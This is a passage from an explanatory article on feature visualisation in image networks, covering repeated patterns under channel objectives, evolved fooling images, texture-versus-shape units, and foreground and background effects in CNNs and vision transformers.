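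Mohan and colleagues found that training one OpenCLIP model increased the number of selective units in its early and middle layers and reduced selectivity in its deep layers. Oriented units are therefore not unique to CNNs, and the filter argument could plausibly explain stripes in the early layers of transformers too.

The experiment does not show how strongly gratings activate these units compared with photographs. A unit can respond more to vertical than to horizontal stripes while responding only weakly to both. Mohan and colleagues also kept the contrast at its maximum throughout, so their results do not show the effect of raising it.

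### Why copies raise a channel's average

Stripes and repeated motifs also appear in visualisations of deep units, where the single-filter argument is weakest. One reason is that repeating a motif increases a channel objective.

In a made-up example, a channel has 7 by 7 positions and there are two candidate images. The first contains an object that activates 12 positions at a strength of 5 and leaves the others at zero. The second is filled with a pattern that activates all 49 positions at a strength of 3.

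| | Object | Repeated pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest activation | 5 | 3 |
| Active positions | 12 | 49 |
| Sum | 60 | 147 |
| Mean | about 1.22 | 3 |

The object matches the unit better wherever it appears, but the repeated pattern has more than twice the mean, so a program that maximises the mean will produce the pattern. An activation of 5 at all 49 positions would give an even higher mean, but a large object may not fit into the picture often enough to achieve this. A small motif or a texture can cover every position.

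This also explains how a filter for a single edge can produce many stripes. Suppose a filter with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) slides along a long row of pixels, and the network replaces negative responses with zero. One edge from light to dark gives 4c where the filter lines up with it and 2c at the positions on either side, a total of 8c. Stripes two pixels wide give 4c at every fourth position, which adds up to 80c over 80 positions, ten times the total for the single edge.

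If negative responses were not replaced with zero, the stripes would give −4c as often as 4c, and the average would be zero. Nonlinear steps can therefore increase the average response to stripes as well as reduce it.

A neuron objective does not reward copies in the same way. In the invented example, a neuron in the middle of the object has an activation of 5, against 3 for the pattern, so the object scores higher. Each neuron also has a receptive field, the region of the image that can affect its activation. Pixels outside this region have a gradient of zero, so the objective does not drive any changes there. Copies inside the receptive field can still increase the activation, and in deep layers this field may cover most of the image, so changing to a neuron objective does not always remove repetition. Most images in *Feature Visualization* come from a channel objective, and repetition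 in such images is only weak evidence that the unit itself detects a repeated pattern.

Class objectives can also reward repeated features. Many CNNs, including ResNet-50, average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions before computing the class scores, so a feature that supports a class adds to that class's score wherever it appears.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe images for the "bell pepper" class that show several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole vegetable. They offer two explanations, and the images alone are not enough to tell which is right. The network may have learned only local features, such as shiny green skin, or it may have learned the whole shape, but optimisation adds more local features more easily than it coordinates pixels across the entire image.

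### Patterns evolved to fool AlexNet

In an earlier experiment, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune tried to separate these possibilities by removing the copies (*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, 2014). They used AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, and produced most of their images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At each step it picks a stored image, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the stored image for any class where the network gives it a higher confidence (predicted probability).

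Nguyen and colleagues compared two ways of encoding an image. The direct encoding stores three numbers for every pixel and alters them independently, so the images look like television static. The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. A CPPN combines simple functions, some of which create regular patterns. For example, a sine function of the vertical coordinate makes a pattern repeat from top to bottom, and a bell-shaped function of the horizontal coordinate makes the left and right halves mirror each other.

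The CPPN images reached a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. With the direct encoding, the median was 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on real validation photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly.

People could not recognise most of the CPPN images without being told the class, but many contained a feature typical of that class. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. Some of these features also work for other networks. A second AlexNet, trained from different random starting weights, agreed with the first on the top class for about 64% of the images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on only about 17% to 21%.

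Many of the images repeated one element many times. CPPNs tend to produce repetition whatever the network responds to, so the repetition alone does not show that extra copies raise the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore removed some of the copies by hand and measured the confidence again. In many images it fell slightly, so the encoding does not fully explain the repetition, but the network remained confident. They concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features instead of the overall structure of objects.

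A small fall in confidence can hide a larger fall in the class score. Suppose there are only two classes and the correct one leads by 10 points before softmax, which gives a confidence of 99.995%. If removing some copies cuts that lead by 30%, to 7 points, the confidence only falls to 99.91%. Measuring the raw score before and after the removal would have been a better test of how much each copy contributes.

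Repetition also appears without a CPPN. Nguyen and colleagues point out that features such as a fox's ears appear many times in the class images that Simonyan and colleagues made by changing pixels directly. No pattern generator was involved, so the copies must come from the network, the objective or the optimiser.

### The same experiment on later networks

AlexNet is now mainly of historical interest. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) repeated the experiment on AlexNet and extended it to ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. In the original settings, the algorithm evaluates about 2,000 images per class for CPPNs and 8,000 for the direct encoding. *SPOOF* also ran both encodings with 50,000 images per class. The table gives the median confidence.

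| Network | CPPN, original settings | Direct, original settings | CPPN, 50,000 | Direct, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 25.89% | 99.15% | 99.91% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 28.67% | 81.82% | 79.51% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 95.08% | 92.41% | 99.49% |

The AlexNet results closely match the originals, but the large advantage of regular patterns disappears with a longer search. In the transformer, static did better than patterns from the start. The gap between 88% and 22% therefore mostly reflects how quickly each encoding finds a suitable image for AlexNet. A CPPN can change the whole picture in a coordinated way by altering a few numbers, whereas the direct encoding has to find useful values for many separate pixels.

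Gupta and colleagues then developed SPOOF, a method that uses neither encoding. It starts from a black image, changes one colour value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if the confidence for the target class rises. After 50,000 attempts per class, the median confidence was 96.85% for AlexNet, 98.02% for ResNet-50 and 99.61% for ViT-B/16. SPOOF had changed only 1% to 4% of the pixels.

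These sparse dots are consistent with the argument that a grating activates an oriented filter far more than a single pixel does. To reach a high confidence, an image only has to give one class a higher score than the others, which does not require an especially high activation anywhere in the network. We cannot infer from the evolved patterns or the dots how strongly a hidden unit would respond to stripes.

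## Does a texture in the image mean that the unit detects texture?

In *Feature Visualization*, one unit from a middle layer of GoogLeNet has the caption "Baseball—or stripes?" The photographs that most activate the unit suggest that it detects baseballs, but the synthesised image suggests stripes. Two other units from the same layer have the captions "Animal faces—or snouts?" and "Clouds—or fluffiness?"

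One reading is that the unit detects stripes. A baseball has rows of red stitches on white leather, which look like short stripes, so baseballs would activate the unit even if it did not detect balls. Olah and colleagues lean towards this reading, since they use the example to show that optimisation separates causes from correlations.

The unit may instead detect baseballs, or a part of them such as the curved seam. The stripes would then be a by-product of the channel objective, which rewards repetition. A seam repeated across a whole image looks much like stripes.

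### Tests that would separate stripes from baseballs

The article does not report any further tests of this unit, but two could help show whether it detects stripes or baseballs. Striped cloth with no ball should activate a stripe detector strongly and a baseball detector weakly. A baseball with its stitching painted out should activate a stripe detector weakly, while a baseball detector should keep some of its response, though probably not all, because stitching helps distinguish a baseball from other white balls.

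Changing the scale, phase and contrast of the stripes would show more precisely what the unit detects. A stripe detector should respond best to stripes of a certain width, whether they are on a ball or a shirt. Changing the phase shifts the stripes sideways, and the unit detects a texture if it still responds after every shift. If the response collapses, the unit needs an edge in a particular place, which is closer to detecting a shape. The test stripes should have about the same contrast as real stitching, because a unit may respond to full-contrast stripes but hardly at all to the fainter stripes in photographs.

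The answer could also be "both". *Feature Visualization* describes a unit in a later layer that responds to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. Another late unit responds to many kinds of balls, so GoogLeNet does have ball detectors, though not necessarily in a layer as early as the baseball unit's. Texture detectors also persist into later layers, according to the appendix of *Feature Visualization*, but they usually respond to more complex textures, such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower. One example responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments, which have little in common except a surface divided by lines.

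### Optimising several different images at once

A single synthesised image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. Diverse visualisation optimises several images together and adds a term that rewards differences between them. Olah and colleagues based their version on the Gram matrix, a summary of texture also used to give a photograph the style of a painting.

Let A(x, y, i) be the activation of channel i at position (x, y) in some layer. The Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of channels:

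G(i, j) = Σ A(x, y, i) · A(x, y, j), summed over all positions

A large entry means that the two channels tend to be active in the same places. For a set of images, the diversity term is

C = − Σ (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖), summed over all pairs of different images a and b

Gₐ · G_b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖G‖ is the magnitude of G. The fraction is 1 when two Gram matrices have the same proportions, and smaller when their proportions differ. The program maximises C together with the unit's activation.

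The term rewards a new texture but not a new position, as an example with two channels and a row of four positions shows. In the first image, channel 1 has activations 1, 0, 1, 0 and channel 2 has 0, 1, 0, 1, so the entries of the Gram matrix are 2, 0, 0 and 2. Moving the pattern along by one position in the second image swaps the two rows of activations but leaves the Gram matrix unchanged. The fraction is still 1, so the move does not increase the reward. If both channels in the second image instead have 1, 0, 1, 0, the entries are 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the fraction falls to about 0.71. The term therefore cannot show whether a unit tolerates shifted stripes.

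The diverse images helped to interpret the unit whose original image seemed to show the tops of dogs' heads. Some of them had fur but no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, whereas the original had only downward-curving edges, which fit a head. If the unit needed eyes or a head-shaped outline, these images should not have activated it strongly, so fur is the more likely explanation, as the dataset examples also suggested. But the article does not give the activation for each image, so a head may still activate the unit more than fur alone.

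Olah and colleagues warn that the diversity term, which pushes the images to differ from each other, can add unrelated content such as eyes. If an image without eyes activates the unit, the unit does not need eyes. But when eyes do appear, the diversity term may have put them there, so their presence does not show that they help activate the unit. The images may also differ in unnatural ways. For the ball unit, a person might want footballs clearly separated from golf and tennis balls, but the diversity term does not ensure this.

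### Texture detectors and shape detectors

Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, used a different kind of diversity to measure whether units care about position. They studied early and middle layers of VGG-19, a CNN trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they optimised a set of images to maximise

L = Σ a(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

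where a(xᵢ) is the activation for image i, and P(xᵢ) is the probability that a model of natural images gives to that image. The distance d compares activations in the preceding layer position by position, so a shifted pattern counts as different. The weights α and λ set the importance of looking natural and of being diverse.

The last term uses the smallest distance between any two images in the set. If it used the average distance, a program visualising a stripe detector could make half the images identical and shift the stripes by half a cycle in the other half. The average would be high, but the set would contain only two different images. Cadena and colleagues then chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

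The researchers found two contrasting kinds of unit, which they call texture detectors and shape detectors. One texture detector responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. The grid's position and angle make no difference, but its spacing and line colour do. One shape detector responds to a circular pattern in the lower half of its receptive field. It is sensitive to the pattern's position, but tolerates changes of colour and small changes of size.

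Cadena and colleagues calculated two ratios to place every unit between these extremes. Each ratio compares the unit's average response to some new images with its average response to its own diverse images.

- For shift invariance, the program optimises one image twice as large as the receptive field, so that crops from any position activate the unit as strongly as possible on average. A texture detector responds to these crops almost as strongly as to its own images. A shape detector responds much less, because most crops have the shape in the wrong place.
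- For the linear combination index, the researchers average the diverse images in pairs, pixel by pixel, and restore their original magnitude. Two versions of a slightly deformed shape still look like that shape when averaged, so a shape detector keeps responding. Two grids at different angles blur into each other, and the response of a texture detector drops.

Units with a high score on one measure tended to have a low score on the other, most clearly in the third block of layers. This was not inevitable, because a unit that responds to stripes of one orientation at any phase would score high on both. Later layers tended to be less shift-invariant than earlier ones.

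The result does not hold for all CNNs. In the early layers of ResNet-50, Cadena and colleagues found almost no units for which crops of the optimal texture resembled the unit's individual images, even though ResNet-50 and VGG-19 learned from the same photographs and classify them about equally well. A striped image from one network is therefore a poor guide to what a similar image from the other means. The experiment also used only synthesised images, so it does not show how the units respond to photographs.

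One shape detector in VGG-19 responds to a circular pattern at the top right with rays pointing to the bottom left. Optimising a large image so that every crop activates this unit, which is nearly the same as using a channel objective, produces what looks like a field of oriented edges, with no sign of the circular pattern. If GoogLeNet's baseball unit detects a curved seam in a particular place, a channel objective could hide the seam in the same way, so a neuron objective would be a better test.

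The same problem affects a stronger claim that Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2016) make in *Every Filter Extracts a Specific Texture in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They ran a photograph through VGG-19 and altered the activations of one layer. At each position, they gave one channel the sum of all the channels' activations and set the other channels to zero. They then optimised an image to reproduce the altered activations. Photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and a riverfront led to the same texture for a given channel. But the target requires the channel to be active wherever any channel was active in the photograph, which is usually most of the image, so even a shape detector would probably produce repeated patterns. The examples also cover only 25 of the network's 5,504 filters.

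### Comparing trained and untrained networks

Some patterns come from a network's architecture rather than from anything it has learned. A simple control is to repeat the visualisation on a network with the same architecture and random weights. If a pattern appears in both, it is probably not evidence of what the unit learned in training.

Cadena and colleagues used this control, comparing VGG-19 with an untrained copy after scaling activations and distances so that both networks started from the same values. In one layer of the trained network, they could increase the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100, depending on the unit, while losing at most 10% of the activation. They could not do this in the untrained network. All 256 trained units in that layer tolerated more variation than the untrained units, so training must produce much of this tolerance.

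Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, applied the control to vision transformers. They visualised randomly chosen units from five trained models of the same basic design, and added one with random weights to check that the patterns came from learning. Early layers of the trained models usually produced simple patterns, but later layers differed:

- Specific textures were prominent in MAE, in SAM (the predecessor of SAM-2) and in a model trained to classify ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet.
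- Recognisable things were more common in CLIP, which learns from captions as OpenCLIP does.
- Complex abstract shapes were more common in DINOv2.

Ramtoula and colleagues judged these differences by eye. They also used a step size ten times larger for CLIP and MAE than for the other models, which could affect the images. But step size cannot explain all the differences, because CLIP and MAE shared a step size and still gave different kinds of image, and the same was true of DINOv2 and the ImageNet-21K model. Training therefore seems to influence whether late units produce textures.

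Comparison with an untrained network has two limits. A pattern that appears only in the trained network must depend on training, but so can adversarial patterns, and it may still be absent from photographs. An untrained network may also fail to reproduce an architectural artefact that only becomes visible with trained weights, such as a grid in the gradient that depends on how unequal the weights are.

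### Classifying images with conflicting shape and texture

Researchers have also asked whether whole networks classify by texture. If they do, textured visualisations would be less surprising. The best-known evidence is the cue-conflict experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, which used images such as a cat with elephant skin.

They started with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, spread evenly over 16 categories such as "bear", "bottle" and "clock". AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classified all of these pictures correctly. Style transfer then combined the shape from one picture with the texture from another, giving 1,280 images. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers converted the networks' 1,000 ImageNet classes to the same 16 categories.

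The measure, often called shape bias, is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. The shape bias was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The formula excludes answers that match neither cue. A network that gives 50 shape answers and 200 texture answers has a shape bias of 20%, however many other images it gets wrong. This matters because a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks, as Geirhos and colleagues note.

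They also showed that training can change a network's preference for texture, so the architecture alone does not determine it. They replaced the textures in ImageNet with those of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to identify the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%.

Burgert and colleagues have three objections to the design. The texture cue also contains colour and pieces of shape, such as contours. It covers the background as well as the object, so a network that pools evidence over the whole image receives more of the texture cue than of the shape cue. The icons people clicked showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also gives examples with ambiguous shape and texture cues. In these images, "texture" effectively means whatever the style-transfer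 program copies, including Gram-matrix statistics, which may not match what people call texture.

### Suppressing shape, texture and colour separately

To avoid forcing a choice, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of the 16 categories. Cutting a photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces disrupts its global shape, and a 6 by 6 grid also disrupts local shape. A bilateral filter smooths fine texture while largely preserving edges, and converting the photograph to greyscale removes colour. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

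The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
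| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling small pieces of the image reduced accuracy far more than any other change. Shuffling preserves the texture inside each piece, so a network that relied only on texture should have stayed accurate. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept barely a quarter of its accuracy, which is strong evidence that such networks don't rely on texture alone.

It is weaker evidence that shape matters more than texture, because the two treatments were not equally severe. In a check on 800 photographs, Burgert and colleagues found that almost the same bilateral filter left 52% of the texture, by their measure, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape. They acknowledge that the filter leaves some texture and that shuffling adds block edges that could confuse a network.

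The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different things. Cue conflict measures which cue determines the network's answer when shape and texture indicate different classes, while suppression measures how much accuracy drops when one cue is suppressed and the others remain. A network can classify by texture when the cues conflict and still need local shape to classify ordinary photographs.

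The answer also depends on the training images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on aerial and satellite images, in which fields and residential areas look like textures, and found that suppressing texture substantially reduced accuracy. In such a network, it is more plausible that a textured visualisation accurately shows what a unit detects. But neither experiment tested individual units.

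### Texture units in networks that classify by shape

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) examined both whole networks and their units. They compared standard and adversarially trained versions of three CNNs on the cue-conflict images, leaving out 80 images whose shape and texture belonged to the same class. The table gives the shape bias.

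| Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% | 65.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 70.4% |

The standard AlexNet's figure is well below the 42.9% that Geirhos and colleagues reported, so the measure seems to depend on details of the procedure. The networks also gave either the shape or the texture class for only 669 to 877 of the 1,200 images. But the increase after adversarial training is large in all three networks.

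Chen and colleagues found more texture channels in networks that classify by shape than in standard networks, although one might expect fewer. They used Network Dissection, which compares a channel's activation map with regions that people have outlined and labelled in the same photographs. It gives the channel the label with the greatest overlap, chosen from about 1,400 concepts that include objects, parts, textures and colours. The adversarially trained GoogLeNet had 34% more texture channels and 102% more colour channels than the standard one, but 20% fewer object channels and 26% fewer part channels. When trained on the ImageNet pictures with random painting textures, ResNet-50 also had more texture and colour channels and fewer object and part channels.

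Chen and colleagues set these channels to zero one at a time to see how a network uses them. A channel's Shape score is the number of images that the network originally classified by shape but classifies differently without the channel. Its Texture score is the same count for images originally classified by texture. In the standard AlexNet, the average Texture score of texture channels was almost twice their average Shape score. In the adversarially trained version, the two scores were about equal.

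Texture units can help a network to recognise shapes. One channel in the standard AlexNet has the texture label "spiralled", and the photographs that most activate it show circular patterns, including car wheels and clocks. The channel's Shape score is 18 and its Texture score is 22. Removing it changes how the network classifies some images with the shape of a clock and some with the texture of a bicycle.

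Some of the extra "texture" units may also have that label because the list of concepts is incomplete. Chen and colleagues suggest adding simple patterns that the list lacks, such as single lines and silhouettes. Without them, an edge detector may be labelled "striped" because nothing on the list fits better. In the first layer of the adversarially trained AlexNet, the channel that best matches "striped" responds to edges. In the last convolutional layer of the standard AlexNet, the photographs that most activate the best "striped" channel include dog faces.

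## How do these patterns push an image toward foreground or background?

A feature visualisation starts as noise, without the subject and background that a photograph usually has. Anything in the finished image that looks like an object or its surroundings comes from the unit, the objective, the regulariser or the starting image, and only the unit's contribution shows what the network detects.

A channel objective tends to produce an image with no main subject, because repeating a pattern across the image raises the summed activation. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), an article on ways of representing an image during optimisation, reports that this objective fills the entire image with copies of whatever strongly activates the channel.

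If a unit detects fur, the program may begin with a furry patch that resembles an animal. Adding fur anywhere outside the patch still raises the sum, so the patch can spread to the edges of the image and the animal's outline disappears. If the unit also responds to the outline, adding outlines elsewhere also raises the sum, so the program is likely to draw many fragments instead of one animal. In both cases, the image can look like a background or a close-up of a surface, even if the unit responds to animals in the foreground of photographs.

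A neuron objective can have the opposite effect, because pixels near the edge of the neuron's receptive field usually affect its activation only slightly. The pattern therefore tends to form in one place, surrounded by leftover noise, and may look like an object even if the neuron detects a texture such as gravel.

Both effects are inferences from the objectives. No published study seems to measure how much of a visualisation is foreground, or to compare that share with the share in photographs that activate the same unit. The share would also be hard to define, because a canvas covered in fur could count as all foreground or all background.

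### Subjects added by the regulariser or the starting image

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) explains why images optimised for the "ostrich" class often contain several heads but no complete ostrich. An optimisation step can raise the "ostrich" score by intensifying the colours of ostriches already in the image or by drawing new pieces of ostrich. The gradient combines both changes, and the program cannot separate them.

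Very strong smoothing produces a single blurry object in the centre of the image. Centre-biased regularisation starts with such an object and then sharpens it, updating the central pixels more than those near the edges. The resulting images have far fewer duplicate fragments, though the method does not guarantee a single object. The images also look more like ImageNet photographs, which typically show one object in the middle.

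The network is the same with and without this regulariser, so a single object on a plain background is weak evidence that the network has learned the whole object. Scattered heads are also weak evidence that it has not.

The starting image can add a background too. To show the different kinds of image that activate a class output, Nguyen and colleagues clustered the class's training photographs. They averaged 15 photographs from each cluster and started the optimisation from that average instead of from noise. For the "fishing reel" class, this produced reels against blue sea, green forest and plain white, as well as reels beside fish. Nguyen and colleagues take such contextual detail as evidence that networks learn typical scenes, not only the most distinctive parts of an object.

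That may be true, but an average of seaside photographs is already blue. Engstrom and colleagues found that in standard networks the activation can rise a great deal while the image still resembles its starting point. Replacing the sea with another background and measuring the activation again would show whether the sea contributes to it.

### Two units that detect what an animal stands on

The gravel unit is in layer 5 of ViT-B/16, the 12-layer transformer that Ghiasi and colleagues mainly studied. A map of its activation at each patch showed that it responds to the gravel, not the lizard, in the photograph that activates it most.

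A unit in layer 6 behaves similarly. Its top photograph shows a wolf amid grass and snow, but the unit is active only on background patches that contain no part of the wolf. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that it detects the combination of grass and snow.

In both cases, a visualisation that looks like a background is correct, not an artefact. The photographs are more misleading here, because someone who saw them without the activation maps might think the units detect lizards and wolves.

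The maps show where a unit is active, but not fully why. In a transformer, every patch can receive information from every other patch, even in the first layer. The unit could therefore be active on gravel partly because a lizard is nearby. A photograph of an empty gravel road and one of a lizard on a leaf would test this. Photographs of grass without snow and snow without grass would show whether the layer 6 unit is active only when both are present.

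In the last layer, an activation map can no longer separate an object from its surroundings. Ghiasi and colleagues show a unit there that responds to shopping carts but is active fairly evenly across the whole photograph. To find out why, they applied the network's final classification step to single patches instead of its usual input, a special vector that does not belong to any patch. Averaged over the patches, it still classified 75.75% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, compared with 84.20% for the normal network. So by this stage, all the patches carry roughly the same information about the picture.

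Foreground objects can also fill the whole canvas because the unit responds to repetition. The visualisation of one unit in a transformer trained with CLIP shows a crowd of people, and the photographs that activate the unit most suggest that it responds to many copies of any object. The repetition in the visualisation is therefore accurate, but the channel objective would probably have encouraged it anyway, so only the photographs are evidence that the unit itself responds to repetition.

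### Do transformers make better use of backgrounds?

Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that visualisations of transformers consistently had better backgrounds than those of CNNs, though they judged this only by eye. This observation led them to test how well the two kinds of network classify photographs with parts missing.

The test images were photographs from ImageNet's training set that come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the labelled objects. The foreground versions mask everything outside the box, and the background versions mask everything inside it. The table gives normalised top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

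| Network | Type | Full image | Foreground only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 99.22 | 95.64 | 31.59 |
| ViT-B/32 | Transformer | 98.44 | 93.91 | 28.10 |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 99.57 | 96.18 | 33.69 |
| ViT-L/32 | Transformer | 99.32 | 93.89 | 31.07 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 98.00 | 89.69 | 18.69 |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 98.85 | 90.74 | 19.68 |
| MobileNetV2 | CNN | 96.09 | 86.84 | 15.94 |
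| DenseNet-121 | CNN | 96.55 | 89.58 | 17.53 |

Every transformer did better than every CNN in both masked conditions. With only the background, ViT-B/16 scored 31.59 and ResNet-50 scored 18.69. Five random guesses among 1,000 classes would include the correct one 0.5% of the time, so the CNNs also get a lot of information from backgrounds.

The transformers were better at classifying a background on its own, but depended on it less when the object was visible. Removing the background lowered ViT-B/16's score by only 3.58 points, compared with 8.31 for ResNet-50.

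The boxes complicate this comparison because the "foreground" images include some background. A rectangle around the wolf, for example, also contains some of the grass and snow at its feet. Ghiasi and colleagues point out that transformers may benefit more from this extra background, because they are better at using background information. They consider it less serious if parts of the object appear in the "background" images, because the object usually lies entirely inside its box.

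Even so, the "background" images can contain useful objects. The researchers masked only the boxes for the correct class, so a photograph of a fishing reel could lose the reel and keep the fish beside it. The shape of the masked rectangle also hints at the proportions of the missing object. The networks had also learned from ImageNet's training photographs, so they may have memorised some of the backgrounds.

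None of these figures measures a bias in synthesised images. Classification accuracy depends on the whole network and on photographs that already have a foreground and a background, whereas a visualisation starts from noise and is optimised to activate one unit. A network could classify backgrounds well with a few units while most of the others detect objects. Conversely, in a network that does not use backgrounds, maximising a channel objective for a fur detector could still cover the canvas in fur. The better backgrounds in the transformer images may also depend on how well the regularisers suited each type of network.

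### Sharp subjects and blurred backgrounds

In many photographs, the subject is in focus and the background is blurred, so the subject contains more high-frequency detail. A network that is especially sensitive to high frequencies may therefore appear to favour foregrounds, even if it does not distinguish objects from their surroundings.

This could affect CNNs in particular. *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Abello et al., 2021) found evidence across several datasets and networks that middle and high frequencies are disproportionately important for CNNs.

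Focus may also explain part of the masking result. Ghiasi and colleagues found it counter-intuitive that transformers make better use of backgrounds than CNNs although they depend less on high frequencies. This is less surprising if many of the backgrounds are blurred, because blurred backgrounds contain little of the fine detail that CNNs rely on. Repeating the experiment with photographs that are sharp throughout would show how much of the difference remains.

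In *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions*, Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024) separated focus from foreground in an experiment on AlexNet and ResNet-50. They worked with tiny changes to photographs, not feature visualisations. For each change ε, they calculated d(ε), which measures how much a layer's activations respond to it. They then searched for the photograph's principal distortions, the pair of changes ε₁ and ε₂ for which the ratio d(ε₁)/d(ε₂) varied most across the layers of the two networks.

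The results were consistent across 100 ImageNet photographs. AlexNet was more sensitive to the distortion concentrated on textured or high-contrast regions, which often belonged to the foreground object. ResNet-50 was more sensitive to the distortion concentrated on smooth regions, such as areas of constant colour. From these photographs alone, AlexNet might seem to respond to objects and ResNet-50 to backgrounds.

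To test this, Feather and colleagues used 72 photographs with foreground masks. They made one copy of each with a blurred background and another with a blurred foreground, using a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels on 224-by-224-pixel images. For each version, they computed new distortions and measured their average squared strength inside the foreground mask.

In the original photographs, AlexNet's distortion was only slightly more concentrated in the foreground than ResNet-50's. Blurring the background increased this difference. Blurring the foreground instead made AlexNet's distortion less concentrated there and ResNet-50's more concentrated. AlexNet's distortion therefore followed sharp regions and ResNet-50's followed smooth ones, whether in the object or the background.

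In the same experiment, versions of both networks trained on images with random painting textures behaved like the standard ones, so the difference seems to depend more on architecture than on this kind of training. The difference does not clearly hold for newer networks. When Feather and colleagues compared a vision transformer with EfficientNet, a more recent CNN, the transformer was more sensitive to distortions containing a grid that matched its patch size.

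The method picks the changes to which networks' responses differ most, so it probably exaggerates the difference between them. It also measures how whole layers, not single units, respond to tiny changes. But it shows that a network can appear to respond more to the foreground when it is responding to sharpness. Any study of the foreground share of visualisations would need a similar control.

### Units that detect a change in focus

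Some units respond to the contrast between sharp and blurred regions. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 of them in an early layer of GoogLeNet. Each responds to a high-frequency pattern on one side of its receptive field and a low-frequency pattern on the other, and responds most strongly at a particular orientation.

In photographs, these units often respond to a textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. They also respond to text in a watermark and to the boundary between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen, so they can be active where frequency changes even if no object ends there. Their visualisations have fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, which could easily be mistaken for an object against a background.

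The researchers checked this interpretation with artificial patterns that had a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. They rotated the patterns and varied the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the units covered all orientations. The patterns contained no objects, so the units do not need an object to respond.

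The network's weights explain the behaviour. These units get their strongest inputs from two groups of units in earlier layers, one responding to high-frequency textures and the other to low-frequency textures. On one side of the receptive field, the high-frequency group raises the activation and the low-frequency group lowers it. On the other side, the effects reverse.

In the next layer, eight of the 20 units most strongly connected to the high-low frequency detectors help to detect object boundaries. These eight also use other evidence, including edges and differences in colour, and often respond in the same way whichever side is sharper. GoogLeNet can therefore use focus as one clue to where an object ends, but a visualisation with a sharp side and a smooth side does not show that a unit has detected an object. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar units in AlexNet, InceptionV4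 and a version of ResNet-50.

### Making unimportant pixels transparent

An ordinary visualisation does not show which of its pixels matter most. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* addresses this by adding a fourth number to each pixel, its opacity, from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). Before the network processes the image, the program places it over a background:

shown pixel = opacity × image pixel + (1 − opacity) × background pixel

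The background changes at random at every step. If it were always black, the program could make an area black by making it transparent. A changing background prevents this because what shows through a transparent pixel is different each time. Photographs and various kinds of noise worked about equally well as backgrounds, provided they were random enough.

Without a further change, the program would make every pixel opaque, since this gives it full control over the image. The article therefore multiplies the original objective by one minus the average opacity:

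new objective = a(x) × (1 − m)

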